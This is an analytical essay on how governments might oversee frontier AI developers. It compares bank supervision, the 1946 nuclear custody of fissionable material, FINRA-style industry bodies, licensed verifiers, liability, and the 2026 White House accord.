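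American history gives Menand some support. In the early nineteenth century, private banks issued their own notes, whose value rose and fell with the health of the issuing bank. Woods traces modern supervision to an 1829 New York law that introduced periodic checks on such banks. Britain fits less well, because its banks created money for generations before formal supervision began in 1979. Menand's theory is about the United States, but the British case suggests that a country can delegate money creation without formally supervising banks in return.

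No legislature delegated the making of AI models to frontier developers, and they do not owe their position to a charter. When a bank complains about its examiners, officials can point out that the government insures its deposits and will lend to it in a panic, but they cannot say the same to OpenAI.

But developers might acquire public privileges. Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's outputs. He also says some agreements among developers to slow down would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. If the US government protected the leading companies from foreign competitors and let them agree how fast to move, it could reasonably ask for supervision in return.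 The companies would then be accepting supervision in exchange for protection from competition, so Menand's argument would apply only by analogy.

Woods gives another reason for watching banks so closely. A deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer, so it cannot outlive the bank, and the public has an interest in the bank's survival. But if Anthropic failed, another company with a copy of the weights could keep Claude running. An AI supervisor would therefore have less reason to worry about a developer's finances and more reason to worry about how it trained, tested and guarded its models.

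A rival history of supervision makes it easier to compare AI companies with banks. *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025), by Peter Conti-Brown, who co-wrote the Wall Street Journal commentary, and the historian Sean Vanatta, describes supervision as a practice that officials and bankers built up over generations, often after crises, to share responsibility for risks that neither legislation nor the market had dealt with. *Futurizing Bank Supervision*, Yadav's review of the book, praises its account of the direct contact between officials and the firms they oversee.

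If this history is right, a government can supervise AI developers without showing that they exercise a public power. It only has to show a serious risk that rules and markets handle badly, and the July attack on Hugging Face is a plausible example. But airlines and chemical plants also carry risks of this kind, and governments oversee them mostly through rules and inspections. Supporters of AI supervision still have to show why lighter oversight would fail, which brings them back to Wills's first condition.

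### Rules for the whole industry

Before 2008, examiners mostly looked at banks one at a time and paid too little attention to the bets that many of them shared. Governments responded with macro-prudential rules, which aim to keep the whole financial system stable. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, adapts these rules to the AI systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production. It argues that AI oversight has the same two gaps as bank supervision had before the crisis. Finding a risk does not guarantee that anyone acts on it, and reviews of individual models can miss dangers that build up across several companies.

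The proposal has two layers. In the first, a government clearinghouse would collect reports of dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches, and pass them to groups of defenders in the affected fields. The second layer borrows from Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel rules a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, so a $100 million loan with a weight of 50 per cent counts as $50 million. The bank must fund a minimum share of the weighted total with its owners' money, so a bank that takes more risk needs more capital.

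For AI, Hughes suggests measuring effective compute at risk, cumulative hours of red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and how robust a model's alignment is. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. The automatic trigger would help with a problem Hughes admits in bank supervision, where officials have sometimes identified a danger but not acted effectively on it.

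The numbers would be hard to choose. Banking regulators can base risk weights on decades of loan losses, yet banks have still found ways to make their assets look safer than they are. Nobody knows how many hours of red-teaming make up for a doubling of compute, and a company could easily add hours of undemanding tests. The proposal lists seven ways the system could fail and includes plans to test it through exercises. Until those exercises produce results, the clearinghouse looks more useful than the formula, because it needs only honest reports.

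### Capture, discretion and leaks

Supporters of supervision admit that it makes capture more likely. AI companies can pay far more than a government, so an examiner may go easy on one of them in the hope of a job there. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract good people despite the lower pay. Woods suggests that bank supervision could become a formal profession, like medicine or law, which might give examiners a reputation to protect among their peers.

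Hughes wants to rotate chief examiners after at most three years at one AI company. The OCC allows up to five years at one bank, but he proposes a shorter limit because AI changes so quickly. Other remedies from banking include a waiting period before an examiner can join a supervised firm, and examinations of the same issue at several companies at once. Rotation would do less than it does in banking because there are so few companies at the frontier. An examiner who spent three years at each of three developers would be back at the first after six years away.

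The objection to discretion is that officials could use it arbitrarily. Two companies might get different treatment for the same weakness, and neither might know in advance what the supervisor wanted. Wills replies that the law should define which companies are supervised and limit supervision to the most serious risks. He also argues that discretion lets supervisors reward cooperation, since a company that shares its problems early can expect less strict supervision. Woods, who defends judgement-based supervision, still considers clear rules a vital safeguard and stresses that courts can review what supervisors do.

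Clear rules are harder to write for AI because experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety. This disagreement is one of the main arguments for flexible supervision, but it also leaves a company with few clear standards to cite when it thinks an examiner has treated it unfairly. The Wharton professors' proposal also raises a political problem. If the president can remove the agency's leaders, a director who fears being fired may ignore an honest report from staff who are protected from political pressure.

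The critic at A Plebe's Site worries most about keeping AI companies' secrets. He thinks their software is too important to national security to share with officials, whom he accuses of leaking confidential data and failing to keep out Chinese spies. He also points out that two banks, Signature and First Republic, failed in 2023 while under supervision. The Wharton professors see confidentiality as a strength of supervision, because banks tell examiners things they could not safely publish.

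The fear of espionage has some basis. In April 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had read its officials' emails, including sensitive information about the condition of banks. Wills accepts that access to company secrets would make an AI supervisor a target and calls for strong security. More specifically, examiners could inspect models on the developer's premises and never take a copy of the weights. An intruder could not then steal a model from the supervisor, but might still find the examiners' notes on how to get past the model's safeguards.

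## The case for public custody of weights or compute

An examiner who inspects a model on the developer's premises, without taking a copy, cannot leak the weights but also cannot switch the model off. Advocates of public custody think this is the basic weakness of supervision, because even under a strict supervisor the company keeps control of the off switch.

Advocates of public custody draw an analogy with central banking. The Fed can set its rate alone because it keeps banks' accounts, and an AI overseer could likewise act alone only on things it holds. They conclude that a public body should hold something a frontier developer cannot do without, which could be the weights, the compute or a key to them.

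The case for public custody of compute depends heavily on whether developers can do without public compute. Banks have no substitute for reserves when they pay one another through the Fed, but a developer that loses access to public chips may buy its own. When the US government took custody of a dangerous technology for similar reasons, the materials it held had no substitute.

### The nuclear precedent

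In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, chaired the group. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that the consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but by March had unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard.

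The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report objected to relying on inspection to control atomic energy, and many of its objections would apply to AI. Peaceful and military work used mostly the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. They would also need to know as much as the operators in a field that changed quickly. Few good scientists, however, would want a job that was largely "policing and auditing". The report estimated that one type of uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors. It also warned that a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

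The consultants instead wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own the large reactors and separation plants. Countries could still do research and generate power with material leased from it. This would make cheating much easier to spot. Under inspection, a uranium mine is legal and the inspector has to find out where the ore goes, whereas under the Authority's monopoly any other mine would be illegal whatever its owner intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the consultants' document became known, calls opening such a mine a "red light". The Authority's staff would also keep up with the technology because they would be developing it themselves.

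Bernard Baruch, the US representative at the United Nations, presented a version of this proposal on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for an international Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous atomic activities, and for punishments that no great power could veto. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch admitted that custody created its own danger, because a country that seized an Authority plant on its territory might build a bomb in only 12 months, while one starting from nothing might need several years. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946) cabled from the US embassy in Moscow. The two governments never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

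Custody did become law inside the United States. President Truman wrote to Senator Brien McMahon that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own or produce fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs (Truman Library, 1946). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, enacted that August, gave a new Atomic Energy Commission title to all such material in the country, with compensation for private owners. It also made the Commission the only legal owner of plants that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

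The Commission could supply material to researchers, doctors and licensed companies, but never enough for any of them to build a weapon. It had to take the material back from anyone who used it unsafely or for an undisclosed purpose. The president had to decide at least once a year how much to produce. Private owners could keep uranium ore, but nobody could transfer significant quantities without a licence. Contractors could run the government's plants under frequent inspection, so the government relied partly on private expertise even under this strict form of custody.

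Custody was workable mainly because uranium was hard to replace. If clay or iron could have yielded atomic energy, the consultants wrote, the problem would have been vastly more difficult. Officials could also count what they held, so stolen plutonium would leave a shortfall, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The government already had nearly all the material because it had built the wartime bomb programme, so Congress took very little from anyone.

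Compute is more like fissionable material than weights are. Chips are physical objects, a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and a data centre big enough for frontier training is hard to hide. But companies already own millions of chips and use them for ordinary business, whereas uranium had few commercial uses in 1946.

The growth of commercial nuclear power eventually led the US government to give up its ownership of nuclear fuel. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors under licence, while the government kept title to the fuel and leased it to them. Early in his presidency, Lyndon Johnson ordered a 25 per cent cut in the production of enriched uranium, which suggests that the government no longer feared a shortage. In August 1964, Congress gave up the government's title through the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act (US Congress, 1964). In *Remarks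 Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (Johnson, 1964), the president called the ownership requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Companies still needed a licence, and the Atomic Energy Commission could still requisition material if it paid for it. After 1970 the Commission could supply fuel to power companies only by selling it, and their remaining leases had to end by mid-1973.

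Government ownership lasted longer in enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable as fuel. Wald writes in the Breakthrough Journal that the two leading enrichment companies are Orano, which the French government owns, and Urenco, a German, Dutch and British consortium, and that only the United States tried to privatize enrichment.

The government's nuclear monopoly lasted 18 years, until a civilian industry had grown up around it. Frontier AI already has such an industry, so public custody of weights or compute would face the commercial pressure that ended the nuclear monopoly from the start.

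### Owning the companies

The most direct form of custody is for the state to own the developers. As sole owner, a government could appoint managers who would stop a release, shut down a model or move its weights to government computers. It would still need the company's engineers, who could resign, and it would have no control over foreign models or already published weights. Unlike the temporary seizure of a failing bank, state ownership would have no end date.

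Many recent proposals stop short of public custody. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which is separate from his later bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes Sanders's two reasons, that the government could use its votes and its seats on each company's board "to block decisions that hurt our citizens" and that the public would share in the wealth AI creates. In Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, he argues that this wealth belongs to everyone because developers trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge.

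Half the votes would let the government veto a release, but probably not force a shutdown if all the other owners objected. Sanders compares his fund to those of Norway and Alaska, which turn oil wealth into public income, but a fund can pay for welfare or dividends without controlling what it invests in. Ownership can bring little control. In August 2025 Washington converted $8.9 billion in grants into a 10 per cent holding in the chipmaker Intel, with no votes or board seats, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*.

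OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund. A small public stake without control would not amount to custody, and Tech Policy Press warns that it could give AI companies political cover and might cost them less than strict regulation.

Others want to go further than Sanders. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) favours a public stake of more than half and argues that executives who predict mass job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants outright expropriation. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Readers took the column as a call to rescue the companies' owners, and a few days later he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would never support that.

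In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control, but only if investors give up on them. Both companies began with promises to put humanity first, which Schneier and Sanders think market pressure corrupted. They also doubt that the business can be profitable, because a model is expensive to train and loses its value within months. Their plan would cost the public less than buying a thriving company, but it would leave the most powerful models in private hands for as long as they made money.

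Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, called for a public ownership stake in AI and cited a risk of "human demise" (Gibbons, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives, and he blamed AI executives for exaggerating the technology's dangers (Fortune, 2026). Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, has warned fellow executives that nationalisation is coming, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that its supporters had momentum.

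Congress was much less supportive. Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican, said he didn't want the government involved in the private sector, and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said the proposal sounded "communist" (Chalfant 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). Democrats won both houses in November, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

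### One public or multinational project

A government could develop frontier models itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three routes to a national project: nationalising developers, starting an independent state project, or forming a partnership with companies. It compares such a project to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. People who prefer an international version often call for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The comparison is loose because CERN publishes its results, while an AI project guarding against theft would keep its weights secret.

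The project would hold its weights and compute from the start, so its directors could stop a training run or keep a finished model off the market without asking a company. One argument for such a project is security. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that developers may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign governments without state help. It also warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement.

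*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership. If training runs eventually cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only the largest technology companies, national governments or an alliance could pay for them. The alliance would be more legitimate because several democracies would answer for it, and safer because frontier training would happen at one cluster with several decision-makers. It might also face less pressure to rush than a single country trying to get ahead.

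However, a public project has no direct control over private developers. To stop them from training frontier models, it would need a law against outside frontier training, or it could buy so much compute that nobody else had enough. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes the second method as a de facto ban that would not require nationalising anyone. Rival governments could still continue their own frontier development.

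Public AI is a more modest idea that works within this limit. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) describes it as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Citizens would have an alternative to Claude or ChatGPT, but the public body could not recall either.

### Public compute and the policy rate

A government could leave the weights with developers while a single public body owned every data centre large enough for frontier training and allocated time on them to companies. That body could cut a developer's share, delay a run or end a lease by changing its own schedule, much as the Authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled the material it leased. It could not recall a finished model that the developer had copied to other machines, and it would need examiners to know what a training run was producing.

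Among the designs for custody, compute allocation is the nearest counterpart to the Fed's policy rate. The authority would carry out its decision on equipment it operates, and could apply it to every developer on the same day. It could also act by degrees, which refusing a certificate does not allow. Suppose a training run needs 9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. The run would take 90 days on 100,000 chips, or 120 days if the authority cut the allocation to 75,000. If the danger passed, the authority could restore the chips.

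A public authority that allocates compute least resembles a central bank when it has to choose among companies. If it gave one developer 100,000 chips and another 50,000, it would be picking winners, as would a commission that certified models one at a time. A uniform price per chip-hour would be closer to an interest rate, but rich developers might just pay it, and then the authority would slow only the poorer ones.

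The authority would also need something close to a monopoly on large clusters, because a developer with its own chips would be like a bank that could create its own reserves. The authority would have to keep lowering its compute limits as developers learned to get more from the same chips, and it would need its own researchers to work out by how much.

### Keys and meters

Shared keys would leave both the weights and the machines in private hands. The developer would encrypt its weights and split the decryption key with a public body, so that neither could unlock them alone. Chips with a protected area, which even the machine's owner cannot read, would load the weights only after both had signed. If each signature expired after a week, the public body could halt a model by not renewing its signature.

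Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the US military held almost the whole stockpile but could not use it without presidential authority, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. With shared keys, the developer would be in the military's position, with custody but no power to authorize use alone.

Requiring a public signature would give the public body only a veto. It could not run the model or see what the model was doing, and the veto would not cover an unencrypted copy. Protection would have to start during training, when the weights are created, before anyone knew how dangerous the model would be. The public body would also need engineers who could check the protection system, because the developer would probably help to build it. In a simpler escrow, the government would keep a complete copy of the weights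 for emergencies. It could run that copy if it had the compute, but could not stop the developer from running the original.

Metering would put the control in the chips. A chip could record how much computing it had done, or require a new digital licence every few weeks to keep working at full speed. The public body would hold only the key that signs the licences, and could slow a data centre anywhere in the world by withholding them, without sending an inspector. However, metering would not show whether the chips were running a dangerous model or a weather forecast, and an owner with enough time and skill might disable the meter.

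The consultants of 1946 expected the Authority to have a similar hold over power reactors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* notes that the reactors would use up their fuel and need more from the Authority, so operators would depend on it for as long as they wanted electricity. Expiring licences could create the same dependence for AI chips if governments persuaded or compelled manufacturers to build in the meters. Chips that developers had already bought would keep working without licences.

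## The case for industry bodies, licensed verifiers and liability instead

Public examiners, shared keys and government data centres would all need officials who understand frontier models well enough to use their powers sensibly, and governments struggle to hire them. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Some industry leaders also fear that a government gatekeeper would delay American models while Chinese developers caught up. Opponents of a public examiner would leave the checking to an industry body, private verifiers or the companies themselves, and some would rely mainly on the courts to punish harm afterwards.

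### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA's power comes from its membership and funding. A brokerage firm must join before it can trade securities, and more than 3,000 firms are members. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's.

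FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and how firms supervise their staff. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite the rules itself, though it rarely does.

FINRA's staff examine members and investigate suspected violations, and they can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. On FINRA's board, 12 governors represent the public and 10 represent the industry.

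A broker who refuses a FINRA examination risks losing the right to trade, much as a bank that refuses its examiners risks losing its charter. Advocates of an AI version therefore accept compulsory oversight, but want a private body with private-sector salaries and industry expertise to enforce it.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version in April 2026. His main argument is that a developer that spends longer on testing releases its model later and loses customers to rivals. He cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety pledge on the grounds that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Congress required all frontier developers to join one body, they could agree on common tests without breaking competition law, and none would lose business by testing properly.

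In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose fines, and a government agency could sue if the body did nothing. In his later article, he adds that the body's staff should also examine models that developers use only internally.

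Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea in June, proposing a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), but with much less access. Independent auditors would check once a year whether a company had followed its own safety framework. They would see predefined sets of documents, such as the model cards in which developers describe their models. The company could deal with any problems before the auditors finished their report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO.

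Google says these limits protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings. But they could also cause an auditor to miss anything the company had not written down in the agreed documents. Google wants audits against common technical standards once such standards exist.

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body that would test frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew. Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful", according to Fortune, and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point.

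Days later, news broke that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for a similar regulator under the SEC. Eastland and Cook reported that it was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

Officials presented the plan to President Trump and several developers in mid-August. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Trump by phone that he opposed it, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relayed a Politico report. David Sacks had thought Hassabis's idea better than direct government regulation, but now offered a looser, voluntary alternative based on the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group. Musk supported Sacks's version, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which also relayed Politico's report.

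Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to start work before the end of 2026. In early December it was still only an idea that policymakers had "floated", according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Compulsory membership would need an act of Congress, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus there on what an AI law should contain.

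### Where the comparison with FINRA breaks down

FINRA regulates brokers and has little say over the investments they sell. An industry body for AI would decide whether individual products could go on sale, and a refusal could cost a developer billions of dollars. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Constitution makes it hard for a private body to hold that much power. Courts let private organisations help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

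FINRA's history suggests that an AI industry body might come under tighter government control over time. When Congress set up the system in the 1930s, the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, imagined the government's power as a shotgun behind the door that nobody would need to use. Self-regulation worked less well than he hoped, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the industry bodies' rules and punishments. Frazier expects the same to happen with AI, because the more an industry body can punish, the more government review it needs and the slower it becomes. He would let private bodies test models but leave the power to block a release with federal agencies, or let a private body's decision take effect only after prompt agency review.

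Critics on the left think a private body would be too weak. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, wrote *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts that industry bodies could have a small role, but fears a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces nearly a century of federal securities law, while an AI body would have no comparable law to enforce. They also quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it.

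Thomas concedes some of this. FINRA was among the regulators that missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, but he thinks a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. This is plausible, but each of the dozen would have far more influence over the body than any one broker has over FINRA. Thomas would fill most of the board with independent members and fund the body through a charge on compute providers, so that its budget did not depend on a few developers.

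Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. An AI body, by contrast, might learn how to make a model break into a power grid, and its early access to every developer's models would make it a prime target for spies. If the government classified too much of the work, the body could become an intelligence agency without an intelligence agency's protections, but if the body avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary first.

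One recommendation is to decide before testing starts what the public, the developer and officials with security clearance would each learn. A public supervisor would face the same problem, but it would be part of a government that already has rules for handling secrets.

### Licensed verifiers and who pays them

Frazier wants several specialised evaluators to compete, each under the agency that already handles its subject, such as the health department for biological risks. Proposals for licensed verifiers rest on similar reasoning. The government would set a required result, for instance that a model must not help a novice make a pathogen, and license private firms to check for it. Verifiers would compete to develop cheaper and more revealing tests, so officials would not have to guess which methods will work on next year's models. Officials would instead watch a few verifiers and withdraw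 the licence of any that missed serious dangers.

Whether a verifier could block a release depends on the version of the proposal. Under "regulatory markets", a developer would need a verifier's approval to release a model. Under "private governance", a developer that joined an approved body would gain some protection from lawsuits, and would lose only that protection if it failed the body's checks. In both versions, the verifier would need enough access to judge the model, and a developer could look for a verifier with less demanding checks.

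Thomas doubts that this would save the government much work. To check whether a verifier's results were valid, officials would need their own tests and would end up repeating what the verifier had done.

The most common objection is about who pays the verifiers. Hughes raises it against the Frontier Act, comparing the bill's evaluators to credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but from the 1970s the agencies charged the companies and banks selling the debt. In the 2000s a bank that had bundled mortgages into securities could approach several agencies and hire the most generous, so a strict agency lost the fee. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

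A verifier of frontier AI might depend more on each client than Moody's does. If it had four clients who paid the same fee, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic recently shared with lawmakers would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

Assessment can work even when companies pay their own assessors. Public companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and after the Enron scandal Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect those accountants. Google names the board as one model for its FARO. But accountants can check a company's books against detailed standards, and AI verifiers have no standards as settled as those.

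Nguyen and colleagues would bar AI companies from funding the writing of standards. The companies could pay for shared testing tools, and would have to commit funding and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. Today, outsiders get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A government could also assign verifiers to developers, which would stop a company from shopping for a lenient one.

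### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to make sure the monitoring worked, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies would also meet to agree on standards. Zuckerberg, who had opposed a regulator, called the accord a significant positive step, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

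The accord covered every major American developer at once, without an act of Congress. It puts responsibility on people who can see problems early, and a board, unlike an outside auditor, can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a warning. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops, so the accord could be a trial run for legislation.

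Under the accord, only the company can stop a release. Its board committee receives the auditor's findings, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. The accord provides for no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so two companies could apply different tests and both claim to comply. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Three months earlier, OpenAI, one of the signatories, had argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the world needed more than voluntary commitments.

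The "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is following the accord's progress. After its first meeting, its chair, Jay Clayton, said the group had set out a "protocol and path" for making sure companies carried out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

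Finance offers a discouraging precedent for voluntary oversight. In 2004 the SEC began to supervise the largest investment banks under a programme that they could join or leave as they chose. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had already collapsed by the time the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008. Cox said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC at least had its own staff monitoring those banks, and the accord does not provide for an equivalent.

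### Lawsuits and competition

Zuckerberg's case against a regulator is mainly about speed. In an August essay, he argued that any policy that delayed a model's release by even a month would put America's lead over China at significant risk. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed the accord. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says Huang claims the government should not impose meaningful regulations on his business, though she is a critic and he might describe his position differently.

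Without a regulator, developers would still have to worry about lawsuits and losing customers. A company that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to prevent it, and it knows the model better than any official. Nobody has to define a safe model in advance, and harmless products reach the market without delay. Businesses that would be badly hurt by a security breach will also avoid a careless supplier. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal more than a voluntary audit, but usually only after someone has been harmed and sued, and before release only the company can decide to hold a model back.

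Liability suits an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face, which had an identifiable victim and a developer that could afford to pay, but it is much weaker against a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $500 million. It therefore has reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies. Courts could impose extra damages for near misses, but Thomas objects that judges or legislators would have to define a near miss, and the technology would change faster than the definition.

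Competition can also discourage safety testing, because a customer can see that one model writes better code than another but not that its developer cut testing short.

Insurers might make up for some of this by inspecting a developer before agreeing to cover it, but their record with large or unfamiliar risks is modest. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the $750 million to $2 billion of cover on a single airliner. Cybersecurity insurers took decades to reduce their clients' risks, and succeeded mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software updates. Similar requirements might make a developer's model weights harder to steal, but an insurer would still have to find out whether a new model was dangerous.

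## What bank examiners can compel, and why the law allows it

Bank examiners, unlike insurers or voluntary auditors, can inspect a company without its consent. Congress could copy much of the wording that gives them this power into a law for AI developers, but some of that wording works for banks because of what banks get from the government in return.

### The power to examine

The main provision dates from the National Bank Act of 1864 and is now section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. An examiner from the OCC, which supervises national banks, may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and may question its officers and agents under oath. The examiner does not have to name a suspected violation first. If a loan committee approves a borrower it rejected a month earlier, the examiner can read the committee's minutes and ask its chair what changed.

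A bank cannot avoid scrutiny of a risky activity by moving it into a sister company, because examiners must also examine the bank's affiliates as far as necessary. If an affiliate refuses, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day, a limit Congress raised from $100 in 1989. That fine is small for a large bank, but the bank could also forfeit all its "rights, privileges, and franchises" for the same refusal. If a bank has not made the recommended changes within 120 days, the OCC can also publish its report on the bank after giving it 90 days' notice.

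The OCC charges banks for their examinations, and the fees are legally not government money. The comptroller sets examiners' pay outside the civil service scales while trying to keep it comparable with pay at the other banking agencies. An AI agency with the same power over pay could offer more than most of government, though probably still far less than a frontier developer.

The U.S. Code's *Administration of Corporation* requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, the interval can be up to 18 months for well-capitalised banks that have less than $3 billion in assets and meet some other conditions.

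Section 484 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code limits who else may inspect a national bank. It reserves "visitorial powers", a government's right to inspect a corporation it has created, mainly to federal authorities, the courts and Congress. In Cuomo v. Clearing House Association (2009), New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for private information about their mortgage lending. The Supreme Court held that he could sue the banks to enforce state law but could not demand their records on his own authority. A federal AI law would have to settle whether states may also inspect AI developers, which could otherwise face both federal and state examiners.

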